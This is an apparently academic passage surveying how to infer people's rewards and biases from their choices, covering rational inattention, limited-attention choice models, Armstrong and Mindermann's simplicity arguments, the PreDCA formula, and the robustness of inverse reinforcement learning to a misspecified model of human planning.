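*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) identifies both people's tastes and the price of information, assuming that people know the correct distribution of their own tastes. The method needs one variable that changes an option's payoff and another that changes how hard it is to learn about the option but not the known part of its payoff. The second requirement is again an exclusion restriction. In data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money, the two variables are the wage and how clearly the advertisement describes the work.

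Workers accept an average task an estimated 2.6 per cent of the time, and the model predicts that they would accept it 12.9 per cent of the time if learning about tasks took no effort. An observer who assumed that workers already knew everything about the tasks would therefore greatly overestimate how much they dislike them. Nobody has tested the model's prediction by removing that effort for these workers. The prediction also assumes that a clear description only saves effort. If a clear description also suggests that the employer is fair and will pay on time, workers have another reason to accept.

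These results cover single choices. Rawat and Rust point out that in a sequential task, the state would have to include what the person has learned so far. A student who spent an hour on the reading list on Monday would be in a different state on Tuesday from one who hadn't, and the observer can't see which state the student is in.

### When every possible choice is not enough

Some families leave the reward undetermined even after the observer has seen every choice the person could face. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) gives an example with three options, illustrated here as places to spend the evening. A student chooses the library over the café, the café over the pub, and the pub over the library. When all three are open, they choose the library. These are all the choices the student could face, and no single ranking can explain them because the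 choices between pairs form a cycle.

Economists have proposed several families for such behaviour. In *shortlisting*, the person first discards any option that another available option beats by one criterion, then picks from the rest by a second criterion. In models of *limited attention*, the person picks the best of the options they notice, and removing an option they hadn't noticed doesn't change which ones they notice. In models of *overwhelming choice*, the person also picks the best of the options they notice, but the assumption about attention is instead that they still notice an option when some of the others are removed. The table gives one explanation from each family.

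| Family | Ranking, best first | What happens before the student applies it | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | pub, library, café | discards the pub whenever the café is open | pub |
| Limited attention | library, café, pub | misses the library if only the pub is open besides it; misses the pub if all three are open | library |
| Overwhelming choice | café, pub, library | notices only the library whenever the library and the café are both open | café |

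All three explanations fit every choice, and each implies that the person has a different favourite. Each family also contains other explanations that fit. Akgün and Gerasimou count 12 explanations by shortlisting, 11 by limited attention and 6 by overwhelming choice.

Choosing a family narrows the answer somewhat. Under limited attention, if removing an option the student didn't choose changes the choice, the student must have noticed that option and ranked it below the one they chose. With all three places open, the student goes to the library, but if the café closes, they go to the pub. All 11 limited-attention explanations therefore rank the library above the café. The overwhelming-choice explanation in the table ranks the café above the library, so the conclusion depends on the family, even though both families fit the choices perfectly.

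Akgün and Gerasimou found the same problem in experiments with real people. One dataset contains choices from all 11 menus that four options allow, and another from 16 menus of up to five options. Most participants chose consistently with a single ranking. For the others, the limited-attention models fitted more people's choices than shortlisting did, but they would also have fitted more random choices. Often thousands of explanations fitted one person's choices perfectly with four options, and hundreds of thousands did with five.

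To reduce these numbers, Akgün and Gerasimou keep only the explanations closest to rational choice, such as those in which the person overlooks as little as possible. Several usually remain. Assuming a single ranking and allowing for a few mistakes typically leaves just one, although it doesn't fit perfectly. The families include rational choice as a special case, so they always fit at least as well, but their extra flexibility also makes the person's preferences harder to identify.

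Stronger assumptions about the biases can make identification possible again. Wang notes that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti found a family of biases in 2014 for which choice frequencies from different menus identify both the person's ranking and how often they notice each option. They assume that the person notices each option independently, with a probability that is the same in every menu. Suppose a student notices the café 30 per cent of the time and the library 80 per cent, prefers the café, and stays at home if they notice neither. They go to the café 30 per cent of the time and to the library 56 per cent, since they choose the library only when they notice it and do not notice the café. They therefore visit the library more often even though they prefer the café. If the café closes, visits to the library rise to 80 per cent, whereas closing the library leaves visits to the café at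 30 per cent. Under these assumptions, removing one option increases visits to another only if the person prefers the removed option, so the café must be the favourite.

This reasoning fails if what the student notices depends on what else is open. If the café is next door to the library and the student notices it mainly when going to the library, closing the library will reduce visits to the café for reasons unrelated to how much the student likes either place.

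## Preferring the simplest explanation

If an observer considers only one family of biases, the choice of family can change which option appears to be the student's favourite. The observer seems able to avoid this problem by allowing every planner and every reward, but treating simpler explanations as more probable. Scientists do much the same when several theories fit their data, so one might expect it to work here too.

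### Why simplicity usually helps

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) calls Kolmogorov complexity the most foundational formal version of Occam's razor. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

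A simplicity prior overcomes the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no learning method does well on every problem. Suppose a student has written on ten Mondays in a row and an observer wants to predict the eleventh. If all sequences of writing and resting are equally probable, the first ten Mondays provide no evidence about the eleventh. Under a simplicity prior, "writes every Monday" is more probable than "writes on the first ten Mondays and then rests", because a program that generates the second pattern has to contain the number ten. The prior helps only if the world is fairly simple, and it seems to be. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that real datasets compress well, while data drawn uniformly at random almost never do.

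When the prior favours the wrong hypothesis, more data usually correct the error. For example, if a student writes on ten Mondays and rests on the eleventh, an observer can reject the hypothesis that she writes every Monday. But all decompositions of a policy into biases and rewards predict the same behaviour, so an observer who starts by favouring the wrong one will keep favouring it however much behaviour they see.

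### Why the degenerate explanations are simple

In the single environment that Armstrong and Mindermann consider, a pair fits the behaviour if $D(r) = \pi$. Their proof uses six basic operations.

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a planner $D$ | the pair $(D, 0)$, with a reward of zero for everything |
| 2 | a reward $r$ | the pair $(D_g, r)$, with the greedy planner $D_g$ |
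| 3 | a pair $(D, r)$ | the policy $D(r)$ |
| 4 | a pair $(D, r)$ | the pair $(-D, -r)$ |
| 5 | a policy $\pi$ | the indifferent planner $D_\pi$, which always returns $\pi$ |
| 6 | a policy $\pi$ | the reward $r_\pi$, which pays 1 for whatever $\pi$ chooses |

Each operation should take only a short program in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, loops over the actions and compares each with the best one found so far.

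Chains of these operations turn any pair that fits the behaviour into a degenerate one. Operations 3, 5 and 1 run the pair to get the policy, build the indifferent planner from it and add the zero reward. Operations 3, 6 and 2 produce the greedy explanation, and operation 4 then flips it. Operation 4 alone flips the original pair. If we call these four chains $F_1$ to $F_4$, a programming language $L$ is *c-reasonable* when, for every pair and every chain,

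$$K_L\big(F_i(D,r)\big) \le K_L(D,r) + c.$$

In such a language, none of the chains adds more than $c$ bits to the shortest program.

The rest of the proof takes two lines. Let $(D_0, r_0)$ be the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying $F_1$ to it gives the indifferent explanation, so

$$K_L(D_\pi, 0) \le K_L(D_0, r_0) + c.$$

No pair that fits is simpler than $(D_0, r_0)$, so the indifferent explanation is within $c$ bits of the minimum. The same argument, using $F_2$ and $F_3$, applies to the greedy explanation and its flip. The proof holds however people actually make decisions, because it starts from whichever pair is simplest.

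Flipping the signs of the true pair adds at most $c$ bits to its complexity. Flipping them again restores the original pair and also adds at most $c$ bits, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$ bits.

### Is the truth more complex?

These proofs do not establish how complex the true decomposition is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any decomposition people would find reasonable has a complexity well above the minimum. If they are right, a simplicity prior favours the degenerate explanations over the true one. They argue for the conjecture only informally, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would come close to solving the whole problem.

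The first argument is that biases contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to specify the size of such effects for each person and each product. This detail alone proves little, because the policy already contains what the person would pay in every case.

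The conjecture therefore depends on whether the decomposition contains information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because human judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. A decomposition that matches one person's judgements would also contain information about that person. This argument is persuasive if "reasonable" means agreeing with human judgement, as they define it. But if there is a fact about what the student wants, disagreement among observers doesn't make the description of that fact longer.

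They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences without finding one. They call this indicative, but not proof. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted draft objected that its version of the assumption had no justification, but found their explanation convincing after reading their reply.

The conjecture could still be false. If the student's brain contains something like a separate planner and reward, the shortest program that reproduces the student's behaviour may work by running them, and the true pair would then be close to the minimum complexity. Physics seems to be like this. The laws of motion and the starting positions of the planets probably give the shortest description of their orbits, although one could write a strange "law" that has the starting positions built in and ignores its input. Whether brains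 are similar is an open question. A brain might instead be a collection of habits and drives, with no part that corresponds to a reward.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also denies that human values are irreducibly complex. People want many things as means to other things, so an observer who knows some of a person's values can often infer others, even about outcomes the person has never considered. These connections between values would shorten the description of the reward, but they would also shorten the description of the behaviour, and the conjecture is about the difference between the two lengths. The inference also assumes that people choose sensible means to their ends, which is an assumption about the planner.

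### What a few bits are worth

Even if the true pair is the simplest, the proofs guarantee only that the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of it. Under a simplicity prior, a ten-bit difference makes the simpler explanation about a thousand times as probable, and a hundred-bit difference makes it about $10^{30}$ times as probable. A degenerate pair can therefore be among the simplest and still be much less probable than the true pair, so if the conjecture is false, simplicity might favour the true pair. The same reviewer noted that the constant in the draft could be large and asked for an upper limit on it. The published paper doesn't provide one and leaves readers to judge which values of $c$ are low enough.

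Which planner and reward pair is simplest depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. For any two languages, the complexities of all objects differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But that number can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a language in which the true planner and reward have the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long one. The simplest pair in this language is the true one, and the language isn't c-reasonable for any small $c$. But only someone who already knew the true decomposition could design it. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

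The language matters for the sign flip in a more ordinary way. A programmer can describe the student as maximising a reward or as minimising a penalty. If the language makes the first description slightly shorter, the simplicity prior slightly favours it, but that preference comes from a convention of the language and is not evidence about the student. The convention can even be in the hardware. One chess program might pick the move with the highest score, while a second negates all the scores and picks the lowest. Running the second program on a processor with the opposite sign convention would produce exactly the same circuit activity as running the first on a normal processor.

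### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. This might seem to favour the greedy explanation unfairly, because the greedy planner computes the reward of every action, and each computation of $r_\pi$ runs the whole policy to find which action it selects. With five actions, this takes about five times as long as running the policy once.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider two measures that include time. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs, and the other adds the running time itself. A fivefold slowdown adds only about 2.3 bits to the first measure but may add a great deal to the second. They show that the planner can avoid this slowdown if it can read the program that computes the reward. The planner checks whether that program has the form "run this policy and give a reward of 1 for what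 it chooses", and if so, runs the policy once and copies the result. The indifferent explanation doesn't need this trick, since it takes hardly any longer to run than the policy alone.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because the greedy explanation has one of the simplest planners and the indifferent explanation has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one can divide the states by some simple rule and use a different degenerate explanation on each side. For example, the student might ignore rewards on weekdays and be greedy at weekends. The sign flip meets this requirement without any such adjustment, because negating both the planner and the reward barely changes the complexity of either.

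### Several tasks

The proofs cover one environment, but the observer may know how the student behaves in many. Preferring simplicity then helps somewhat, because a planner that is just a lookup table needs new entries for every environment. The student's paper-writing task has 600 states and two actions, so a table could need up to 600 bits for each deadline, or 12,000 for twenty. A planner that really plans needs no additional bits, because it calculates what to do in each new environment.

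Preferring simple explanations also limits how the observer can relabel rewards, because the planner has to contain a description of the change it undoes. Specifying which of twenty rewards to reverse takes about twenty bits, which makes each such explanation about a million times less probable. Reversing all twenty takes only one short instruction, so the preference for simplicity doesn't rule out a complete sign flip.

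The indifferent explanation also has a version that survives. Let $D^*$ and $r^*$ be the true planner and reward, and define a planner that stores both of them and ignores the reward it receives:

$$D'(w, R) = D^*(w, r^*) \quad \text{for every reward } R.$$

$D'$ and a reward of zero together predict the student's behaviour in every world, including worlds the observer hasn't seen. This pair is only slightly longer than the true pair, and the difference doesn't grow with the number of worlds. If the student has a different reward in each task, $D'$ can store all the rewards and use a constant reward as a label for the one that applies.

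At the crossroads, the greedy explanation worked only if the reward changed when the buildings swapped, so an observer who assumes a fixed reward can reject it. Preferring simplicity wouldn't be enough to reject it, because a short program could compute the changing reward by running $D^*$ and assigning a reward of 1 to whatever $D^*$ chooses.

### Where simplicity is needed

A simplicity prior is more useful when the rewards in one task are known. Those rewards alone don't exclude a planner that maximises reward when writing, resting and tidying are worth 6, 2 and 1 and minimises it otherwise. But that planner's program has to contain the three numbers and an instruction to treat them differently, so the prior favours the planner that always maximises. A planner that always minimises would be just as simple, but it doesn't fit the person's behaviour in the known task.

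The planner that stores the true rewards also takes many bits to describe when the known tasks have different rewards, because it must contain a copy of each one, whereas an ordinary planner receives them as input. In the gridworld experiment, seven squares of each grid had a reward. Recording which seven takes roughly 30 to 40 bits per grid, or more than 200,000 bits for 7,000 known tasks. If every known task had the same reward, the planner would need to store only one, which would add little to the length of its description.

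An observer can't rely on simplicity to choose between ways of splitting the same behaviour into a planner and rewards, but needs it to generalise a planner from known tasks to new ones. Neural networks already favour simplicity to some degree, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* reports this tendency even in untrained language models.

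### Goals as short descriptions

A natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that simplicity shouldn't be the only criterion. People's goals are fairly simple, and people are fairly good at reaching them. Requiring an explanation to fit both assumptions seems to exclude a student who wants nothing and a student who always does the opposite of what they want.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a *device*, which follows a rule linking its inputs to its outputs, with describing it as an *agent*, which pursues a goal. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish doesn't explain the shape of the path. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. Describing the Go program AlphaGo as a device means listing the many seemingly arbitrary numbers in the network that chooses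 its moves, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

Orseau and colleagues start with equal probabilities for the two types, device and agent, and update them by Bayes' rule as they observe behaviour. In their gridworld, a device reacts to its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. An agent heads for one of four coloured balloons but makes errors at an unknown rate.

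The indifferent explanation is a device, so the method compares it with the agents instead of excluding it. The general version allows every program, so a device can contain an interpreter that runs any agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that interpreter, just as the planner that stores the true planner and reward is only slightly longer to describe than the true pair. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also counts computing time for devices, which greatly weakens this bound. But their model doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each goal twice. This also works against the greedy explanation, whose goal is about as long as the behaviour it copies, because that length counts twice in a goal but only once in a device.

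The sign flip is harder to exclude because the error rate may be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with an error rate near 1 almost always avoids the best action. If there are two actions, the probability of a particular record of $T$ choices with $m$ errors is

$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}}.$$

Negating the goal turns every error into a correct choice and every correct choice into an error, and $\binom{T}{m}$ equals $\binom{T}{T-m}$. If a student takes the better of two desserts on 27 days out of 30, the record therefore has a probability of 1 in 125,860 under both the true goal and its negative. The observer can break the tie by assuming an error rate below one half. With more than two actions, an agent that avoids the best one picks evenly among the rest. The family of planners therefore excludes a student who reliably takes the worst action, which removes the exact symmetry between a goal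 and its negative.

### Comparing the student with random policies

*PreDCA*, a post about a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, describes a measure that combines simplicity and competence in one formula. In the notation used here, the probability of a reward $r$ given the policy $\pi$ is

$$P(r \mid \pi) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(r)}}{\Pr_{\sigma \sim \xi}\big[V_r(\sigma) \ge V_r(\pi)\big]}.$$

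The numerator is larger for simpler rewards. The denominator is the probability that a policy $\sigma$, drawn at random from some distribution $\xi$, does at least as well as the student under $r$. If one random policy in a million does that well, the denominator adds about twenty bits to the reward's score, enough to offset a twenty-bit description.

A reward of zero for everything gains nothing, because every policy does equally well under it. Negating the true reward also gains almost nothing if the student is competent, because nearly every random policy then does at least as well as the student. The true reward scores higher than both if it is short and few random policies do as well under it as the student does.

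Whether the greedy explanation loses depends on $\xi$. A reader of *PreDCA* pointed out that if all action sequences are equally probable, the formula may favour a reward that gives 1 for acting exactly as the person's brain would. Describing the brain takes a fixed number of bits, while the chance that a random sequence matches its choices shrinks as the record grows. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for the random policies. A random policy then matches the student's with a probability of at least about $2^{-K(\pi)}$. The greedy reward gains at most about $K(\pi)$ bits and takes about as many to describe, so its advantage disappears.

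But the same change limits how far the true reward can lead. Suppose a program of $p$ bits can compute the best policy for any reward in the student's world. Adding the description of $r$ gives a program of about $K(r) + p$ bits whose policy does at least as well as the student's. The gain in bits minus the cost of the reward is therefore at most about

$$\big(K(r) + p\big) - K(r) = p.$$

The true reward's advantage over the zero reward is at most about the length of a planning program, which again depends on the language. That may be enough in practice, since even a fifty-bit advantage is very large. Counting computing time could increase the advantage, because planning well often takes far more computation than checking how much reward a policy earned.

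The measure is least helpful with strong biases. One example is the student who rested for 16 evenings and missed the deadline, with finishing again worth 10 and each evening off worth 0.1. Someone who tossed a coin every evening would do at least as well 43 per cent of the time, so the true reward gains only 1.2 bits. The negated reward gains 0.5 bits, because the coin-tosser does at least as well under it 71 per cent of the time. Describing either reward almost certainly takes more than two bits beyond the zero reward, so the formula favours the zero reward, under which the student wants nothing. The formula doesn't include the planning fallacy, which could explain the missed deadline, and treats the student as somebody who optimises badly.

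Competent behaviour can also serve a wrong reward that isn't degenerate. Another reader of *PreDCA* compared happiness defined as certain chemical states in the brain with happiness as people would understand it after reflection. Compared with random policies, human behaviour probably serves both about equally well. The chemical version is probably simpler, so the formula would score it higher, even though a machine that maximised it might keep human brains in vats.

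## Whether these assumptions are weaker than assuming rationality

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan well, so it explains the student's missed deadline by what the student wants. The five assumptions behind the joint methods look weaker, since most of them allow for a student who plans badly. But "weaker" can mean that an assumption allows more planners, leaves more rewards possible, or does less harm when it is slightly false. An assumption can be weaker in one of these senses but not in another.

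### Which planners each assumption allows

Rationality here means that the demonstrator plans optimally in every task. An assumption is *strictly weaker* than rationality if it holds whenever the demonstrator is rational and also in some cases where the demonstrator is not.

Assuming that a person plans the same way everywhere is strictly weaker than assuming rationality. Someone who plans optimally everywhere meets this assumption, but so does a student who underestimates every task by 40 per cent. Assuming near-optimality is also strictly weaker, because a perfect planner loses nothing and so satisfies any bound on the loss. Shah and colleagues' second algorithm combines these two assumptions, so in theory it assumes less than rationality, although its neural network could only approximate an optimal planner.

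Assuming that a person's planner belongs to a family of biases is strictly weaker than assuming rationality only if the family includes the optimal planner. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting of a fixed strength allows exactly one planner, just like an observer who assumes optimality. An observer who assumes that students underestimate their work by 20 to 80 per cent allows many planners, but will misread a student who estimates correctly.

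Knowing some of a person's rewards neither implies that they are rational nor follows from it. We can know that a chess player wants to win however badly they play, and we can assume that someone plans perfectly without knowing anything they want. Schwarzer and colleagues go furthest in using known rewards without assuming rationality, since their method has no planner. They prove that, given enough examples of behaviour paired with rewards, the method infers rewards as accurately as the behaviour permits, even if the person is gesturing rather than attempting the task.

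A preference for simplicity makes some explanations more probable than others, but it doesn't exclude any planner. A rational person may also have complicated wants.

The table compares all of these with rationality. It treats known rewards as an addition to a shared planner.

| Assumption | Indifferent planner, zero reward | Greedy planner, reward for whatever was done | Sign flip | Compared with rationality |
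|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning in every task | Rules out the planner but not the reward | Leaves the reward possible | Rules it out unless all options are equally good | The same |
| One shared planner | Rules it out if behaviour varies within one world, but rewards that serve only as labels remain | Rules it out only if the reward stays fixed while the world and the behaviour change | Leaves it | Strictly weaker |
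| Known rewards in some tasks | Rules it out if behaviour varies between known tasks in one world | Rules it out if the demonstrator passed up the highest immediate reward in a known task | Rules it out where the reward affects the choice, and needs simplicity elsewhere | Neither weaker nor stronger |
| Loss below one half | Leaves it | Leaves it | Rules it out | Strictly weaker |
| Bias family | Rules it out unless the demonstrator chooses at random | Leaves it if the family includes people who ignore the future | Rules it out if the family requires a positive $\beta$ | Weaker only if it contains the optimal planner |
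| Simplicity | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Neither weaker nor stronger |

The assumption of rationality fixes the planner, but the zero reward and the greedy explanation's reward remain possible unless the observer also restricts the reward.

### More planners leave more rewards

If an assumption allows other planners as well as the optimal one, every reward that fits the behaviour under rationality still fits it. A strictly weaker assumption can therefore never narrow down the reward further from the same behaviour, but it gives the observer a better chance of keeping the true reward among the candidates. When the student misses the deadline because of a planning error, an observer who assumes rationality has usually excluded the true reward.

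Known rewards avoid this trade-off because they add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

Even if the person is rational, a reward that fits their behaviour in the old world can mislead in a new one, as at the crossroads. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, after removing differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. A reward and its negative are then at distance 1. They prove that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, some two rewards that fitted the old behaviour are at distance 1 from each other in the new world. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and smoothed planners, provided the reward may depend on where an action leads.

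For example, suppose a bus gets the student to the library on 90 per cent of evenings and breaks down on the rest. Add 100 to the reward for arriving and subtract 900 from the reward for a breakdown. The additions average out to zero, so they don't affect the student's choices and the observer can't detect them. If breakdowns rise to 11 per cent, the same additions average −10, and staying at home may now be the better choice under the inferred reward. Since the additions could have been a thousand times larger, any change in the breakdown rate, however small, could make the inferred reward misleading.

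### When the model of the planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues show that in the worst case, even a tiny error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed planner and any set of observations, there is a possible true planner arbitrarily close to the assumed one for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

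In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward favours numbers near 0 if a parameter $\theta$ is close to 0, and numbers near 1 if $\theta$ is close to 1. The observer sees only one pick, the number 1, and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But $\theta is actually about 0, and people with such a $\theta$ are also irrationally drawn to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so small that the observer's model of the person is almost perfect, but the one observed pick fell inside it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to lie exactly where the observations fall.

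Their bound from the gridworld discussion, which keeps the error in the reward proportional to the error in predicted behaviour, excludes such cases. Its main condition, *log-concavity*, means roughly that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it doesn't become attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate won't make them switch to vanilla. The condition can fail even in simple environments. On one grid of nine squares, moving up is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

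They also bound the error in predicted behaviour for particular biases. If the observer assumes a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ and the person's is $\gamma$, the error is at most

$$\frac{2\,k\,R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)(1-\gamma)}\;|\hat\gamma-\gamma|,$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. The bound shrinks with the mistake, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it comes to 500. Guessing blindly about someone who always takes the same one of five actions gives an error of only 1.6 on this measure.

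The experiments are therefore more informative than the bound. In three gridworlds, a demonstrator could walk past lava to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated that risk and others discounted the future too steeply, but the observer assumed they did neither. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the observer's model of the demonstrator, but less than proportionally. The same happened in the Lunar Lander game when simulated players misjudged the engines or hadn't finished learning to play.

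In all of these experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate let every state and action have its own reward, and their conclusions are much more pessimistic. If the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one on the scale they use, and two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated.

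Potential shaping explains why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98, and a reward adds 980 for entering the library and subtracts 1,000 the following evening. Under that assumption the two amounts cancel, because the later loss counts for 980. If the student's discount factor is actually 0.99, the loss counts for 990, so each visit lowers the student's discounted total by 10. The observer can't distinguish this reward from one without the two amounts, although the two rewards are very different to the student. When the only unknown is the value of the goal, the reward can't include such amounts.

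The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that restricting the reward protects an observer more than slightly improving the planner does. Bias families let the discount factor vary, which avoids assuming a wrong value, but the observer then needs further assumptions to identify the right one.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no planner model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is safe against arbitrarily small errors in predicted behaviour. This result is less worrying, because a small error may reverse only a preference the student barely has. For example, if the student writes 50.1 per cent of the time, a model that is off by a fifth of a percentage point can lead us to infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, and suggest excluding these.

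### Which errors do no harm

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors leave the result intact when the observer has unlimited data and the correct world model and discount factor.

An observer who assumes an optimal planner has no margin for error about how the person plans. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about $\beta$ and still rank all policies correctly, even if the person's noise depends on what they want. If the observer only needs to find the best policy, the margin is much wider, because assuming Boltzmann rationality then gives the right answer for any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A student who chooses the best option 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random meets this condition, and so can one whose mistakes follow a more complicated pattern.

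A wrong $\beta$ does no harm here because it only rescales the inferred rewards, as long as the method permits rewards of that size, as Villin and colleagues note. This seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues, who found that overestimating $\beta$ is harmful. The results differ because their observer saw only five answers and compared 1,000 fixed candidate rewards, so it couldn't rescale the rewards freely to make up for a wrong $\beta$.

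They show how a single mistake then counts against the truth. If the person picks an option worth $d$ less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most

$$\exp(-\hat\beta\, d),$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the value the observer assumes. For $d = 1$ and $\hat\beta = 1$, this is 37 per cent. For $\hat\beta = 10$, it is about 1 in 22,000, so one slip is enough to make the observer all but discard the true reward. Underestimating $\beta$ makes the observer too cautious instead.

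Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating a person's rationality is harmless if the person never errs, because the true reward then always has the highest likelihood. Their proof seems to be mistaken, since a reward with a wider gap between the same options would fit faultless choices even better. But the inferred reward still ranks the option the person chose highest, which is often all that matters.

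A well-chosen $\beta$ can't account for every bias. In simulations, estimating it from known rewards helped with short-sighted demonstrators and with those who cared mostly about the most intense moments. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and even where it helped, a model of the actual bias often did much better. Asking people easier questions may help more. When people made many errors, the observer learned more from a choice between two paths than from a demonstration. In one study, seven people had to demonstrate paths with slippery controls, but they chose between paths almost perfectly.

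Assuming Boltzmann rationality is thus safer than assuming optimality when the assumption is slightly false. It tolerates the widest range of errors when the best action is always the most frequent one, but then the observer can read the best policy directly from the behaviour, without inferring a reward. The reward becomes useful when conditions change, and according to Skalse and Abate's other results, the guarantee doesn't extend to new conditions.

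### What data can refute

An observer might worry less about an assumption that the data could show to be false. In a single task with unrestricted rewards, no data can show that the person is irrational, because some reward always makes their behavior optimal.

Assuming the reward stays fixed while the world changes makes Boltzmann rationality testable. Suppose the student can write, rest or tidy in each of 600 states, and the observer knows $\beta$ and the discount factor. Observing the student in two worlds gives 1,800 equations, one for each state and action, with 1,200 unknown values. If no set of values solves them all, the observer has made a false assumption. The failure doesn't show which one, because the student might plan differently from the model, want different things in the two worlds, or face different transition probabilities from those the observer assumes.

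A bias family can fail in the same way. An observer estimates the student's present bias $\kappa$ by dividing the log-odds of choosing cake a day ahead by the log-odds of choosing it when both desserts are on the counter. If these were −0.3 and −0.2, $\kappa$ would be 1.5, meaning that the student cares more about tomorrow than about today. The family includes no such bias, so the observer would have to give up the family or admit that the cake isn't worth the same on both occasions.

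No behaviour can contradict the assumption of a shared planner while both the planner and the rewards are unconstrained. The assumption can fail if the observer knows that two tasks have the same world and the same reward, but the student behaves differently in them. This can happen because the student learns, as when someone who has written ten papers no longer underestimates the eleventh. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes treat their policy as fixed over time.

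Behaviour can't contradict the assumption that a person is near-optimal unless the observer knows some of the person's rewards, because any behaviour is optimal if every reward is zero. Behaviour can never contradict a preference for simplicity.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence for an assumption than it seems. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, no reward made a Boltzmann-rational model fit the behaviour of extreme optimists, so an observer could have noticed that the model was wrong. For extremely short-sighted demonstrators, the model fitted almost perfectly, but the inferred reward was still worse than the one inferred with the right model. Many rewards fitted about equally well, so an observer could not tell from the fit which was true.

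No test of behaviour can help with the sign flip, because whatever refutes an explanation refutes its flip too.

Intervening in a person's situation can reveal biases that can't be learned from observation alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who repeatedly chooses between options, learns from the results, and may misperceive them. The observer sees only the choices. Suppose a café serves good coffee on 60 per cent of days, but a student notices only half of the good cups. The student then behaves exactly like an unbiased student at a café that serves good coffee on 30 per cent of days. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using only the choices can distinguish such a pair better than guessing, however long it observes them.

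*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is different because it depends on the person's beliefs. A student who is sure that the café is good may explain away every bad cup, and in Biechy and colleagues' model may keep going to a worse café forever. If the observer arranges a long enough run of bad cups, an unbiased student will go elsewhere and a biased one will probably stay. This test works only if the student starts out confident and the observer already has a model of both kinds of student. It wouldn't help with the student who misses half of the good cups, because that student recognises bad coffee as well as anyone. It also can't rule out the sign flip, which predicts the same response to the bad cups. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

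### Whether a little rationality is enough

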